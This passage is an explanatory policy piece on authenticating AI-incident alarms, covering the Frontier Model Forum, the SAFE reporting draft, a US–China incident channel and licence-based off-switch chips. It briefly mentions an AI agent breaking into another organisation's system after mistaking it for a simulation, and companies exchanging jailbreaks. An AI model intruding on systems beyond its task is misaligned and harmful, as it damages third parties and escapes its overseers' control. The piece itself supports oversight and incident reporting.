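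Norhaven will face the same problem as long as only some AI companies sign their alarms. If it believes unsigned alarms from the rest, an attacker will claim to work for one of them. Norhaven can keep a record of which companies sign and be suspicious of any unsigned alarm that arrives in their name. To check an alarm from any other company, it has to phone the company on a number that didn't come with the alarm.

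The study also advises against replacing a key straight after a warning, because phones that have already switched to the new key would reject follow-up messages signed with the old one. Larkfield should likewise wait to replace the key that signed an alarm until it has sent any updates or retraction, unless someone has stolen the key.

### Sharing between AI companies

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum lets recipients use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged jailbreaks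 (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures.

The Forum says its legal and technical infrastructure keeps these exchanges secure and confidential, but it hasn't published how a member confirms who sent an item. With only six members whose staff know each other, a shared platform with good logins may be enough. The Forum also designed the arrangement for continuous learning, not for urgent alarms. It plans to include other AI companies and build channels to governments, and as it grows, fewer recipients will recognise a sender's name or voice. The six members could now exchange root keys at one of their meetings, in 15 pairwise exchanges, and use them to start a curated list.

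A newer proposal comes closer to Larkfield's situation. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote it. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for failures that recur. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft sets these deadlines:

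| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Under the draft, members would have to report it if their AI system broke into someone else's system, even if the AI mistook its target for a simulation. They would also keep evidence, including the identities and credentials the AI agent used. The draft offers no legal protection to companies that report.

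The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that SAFE should be neutral, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. The announcement doesn't explain how SAFE would authenticate reports, or how an affected company would know that a warning was genuine. Authentication also affects neutrality, because a vendor that ran the system for deciding which reports were genuine could keep out reports about its own products before SAFE made any findings about them.

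SAFE could avoid this by letting members keep their own roots and publishing a list of those roots. The list's signing key should be under threshold custody, so that several organisations have to sign each new version and no vendor alone can remove a competitor. The draft invites government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", so they would presumably have no share in the key. They could still install the list and use it to check reports they receive directly.

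### The channel between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that he didn't explain how it would work. Six days later China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents, and the White House described the agreement in similar terms. Neither said what would count as an incident or which agencies would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. They also haven't said how they would authenticate each other's messages.

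Two governments don't need a shared root or a bridge, because their officials can exchange public keys in person at the next meeting, together with spare keys in case somebody steals the first ones. The steps before a message reaches the channel are harder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. A report from Larkfield would therefore go to an American agency, which would sign its own message to Beijing. Chinese officials might also want to see Larkfield's signature, to be sure that nobody in Washington had rewritten the report. The Americans might refuse, since the signature would reveal which company had lost control of a model.

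A government may also hesitate to sign an admission that its rival could publish. The two sides could instead share a secret key and attach to each message a code computed from the key and the text. The Chinese official could be sure that the message came from the Americans, because only they and her own side have the key. But she couldn't prove it to anyone else, since she could have computed the code herself. This would probably make both sides more willing to use the channel, though a third country that received a forwarded message would have to trust the side that forwarded it.

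### Certificates and licences in AI chips

Governments that agree to limit AI development will also want evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to get it. Some, such as whistleblower programmes, rely on people, and others rely on devices attached to AI chips or on security features inside them. One option inside the chips is a workload certificate, a hardware-backed statement about what a chip has computed, which could help inspectors confirm that a country had declared its large AI projects truthfully.

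These certificates depend on attestation, so their trust anchor is normally the chip's manufacturer. Chinese inspectors would have to trust NVIDIA's root, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges. They call for published chip designs and a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its design. Such a scan could reveal an extra circuit, but it could not show whether the factory had copied a private key.

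Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, goes further and proposes chips that stop working unless somebody keeps authorising them. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would work like this:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
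3. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

The chip is now the relying party, and its trust anchor is built into the silicon. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

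This chip stops when no new licence arrives, so it stops even if somebody has hidden it and cut it off from the internet, where an ordinary stop order couldn't reach it. But the design is slow in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down data centres. If they last three days and an alarm arrives just after a renewal, the chip can run a dangerous model for three more days.

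Whoever steals the authoriser's private key can license any chip, and nobody can replace the matching public key in existing chips. If someone destroys every copy of the private key, the chips stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum of independent parties who must cooperate to sign. He leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement.

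According to Ansari, nobody has built a working prototype of such a licence system. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the system.

### Should each country hold its own keys?

For keys that sign alarms, national control is the better choice. Each country can run its own root for its companies and regulators, accept other countries' lists, and drop any that prove unreliable. Foreign officials then cannot silence a domestic alarm, and a country that misuses its root mainly damages its own credibility. Countries can also start without waiting for a treaty. The main weakness is that a government may suppress an alarm about one of its own projects. To reduce this risk, other countries could agree to accept alarms from a second authority in that country, such as one run by an independent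 evaluator.

Licences are different, because whoever can refuse one can switch off somebody else's chips. Suppose that countries A and B have agreed to limit their largest AI projects, and that a neutral body might also hold a key:

| Signatures that a chip in A requires | Can A run the chip against B's wishes? | Can B switch it off against A's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| A's | Yes | No |
| A's and B's | No | Yes |
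| Any two of A's, B's and the neutral body's | Only if the neutral body agrees | Only if the neutral body agrees |

If country A alone signs licences for its chips, country B gains nothing from the system, because A can break the agreement and keep licensing its own chips. National keys would still help against thieves and smugglers, who are closer to what Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop.

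Joint control makes the limit binding on both countries. But if both must sign, B can shut down A's hospitals and laboratories along with the project that breaks the agreement, and may threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification methods that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A neutral body with the deciding signature would meet that condition, but both countries would then have to trust its staff and computers more than they trust each other.

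Rival governments will probably accept joint control only for chips in a few declared data centres that do no military or essential civilian work. They would have to agree before production starts, since nobody can add a second government's key to the circuits of a finished chip.
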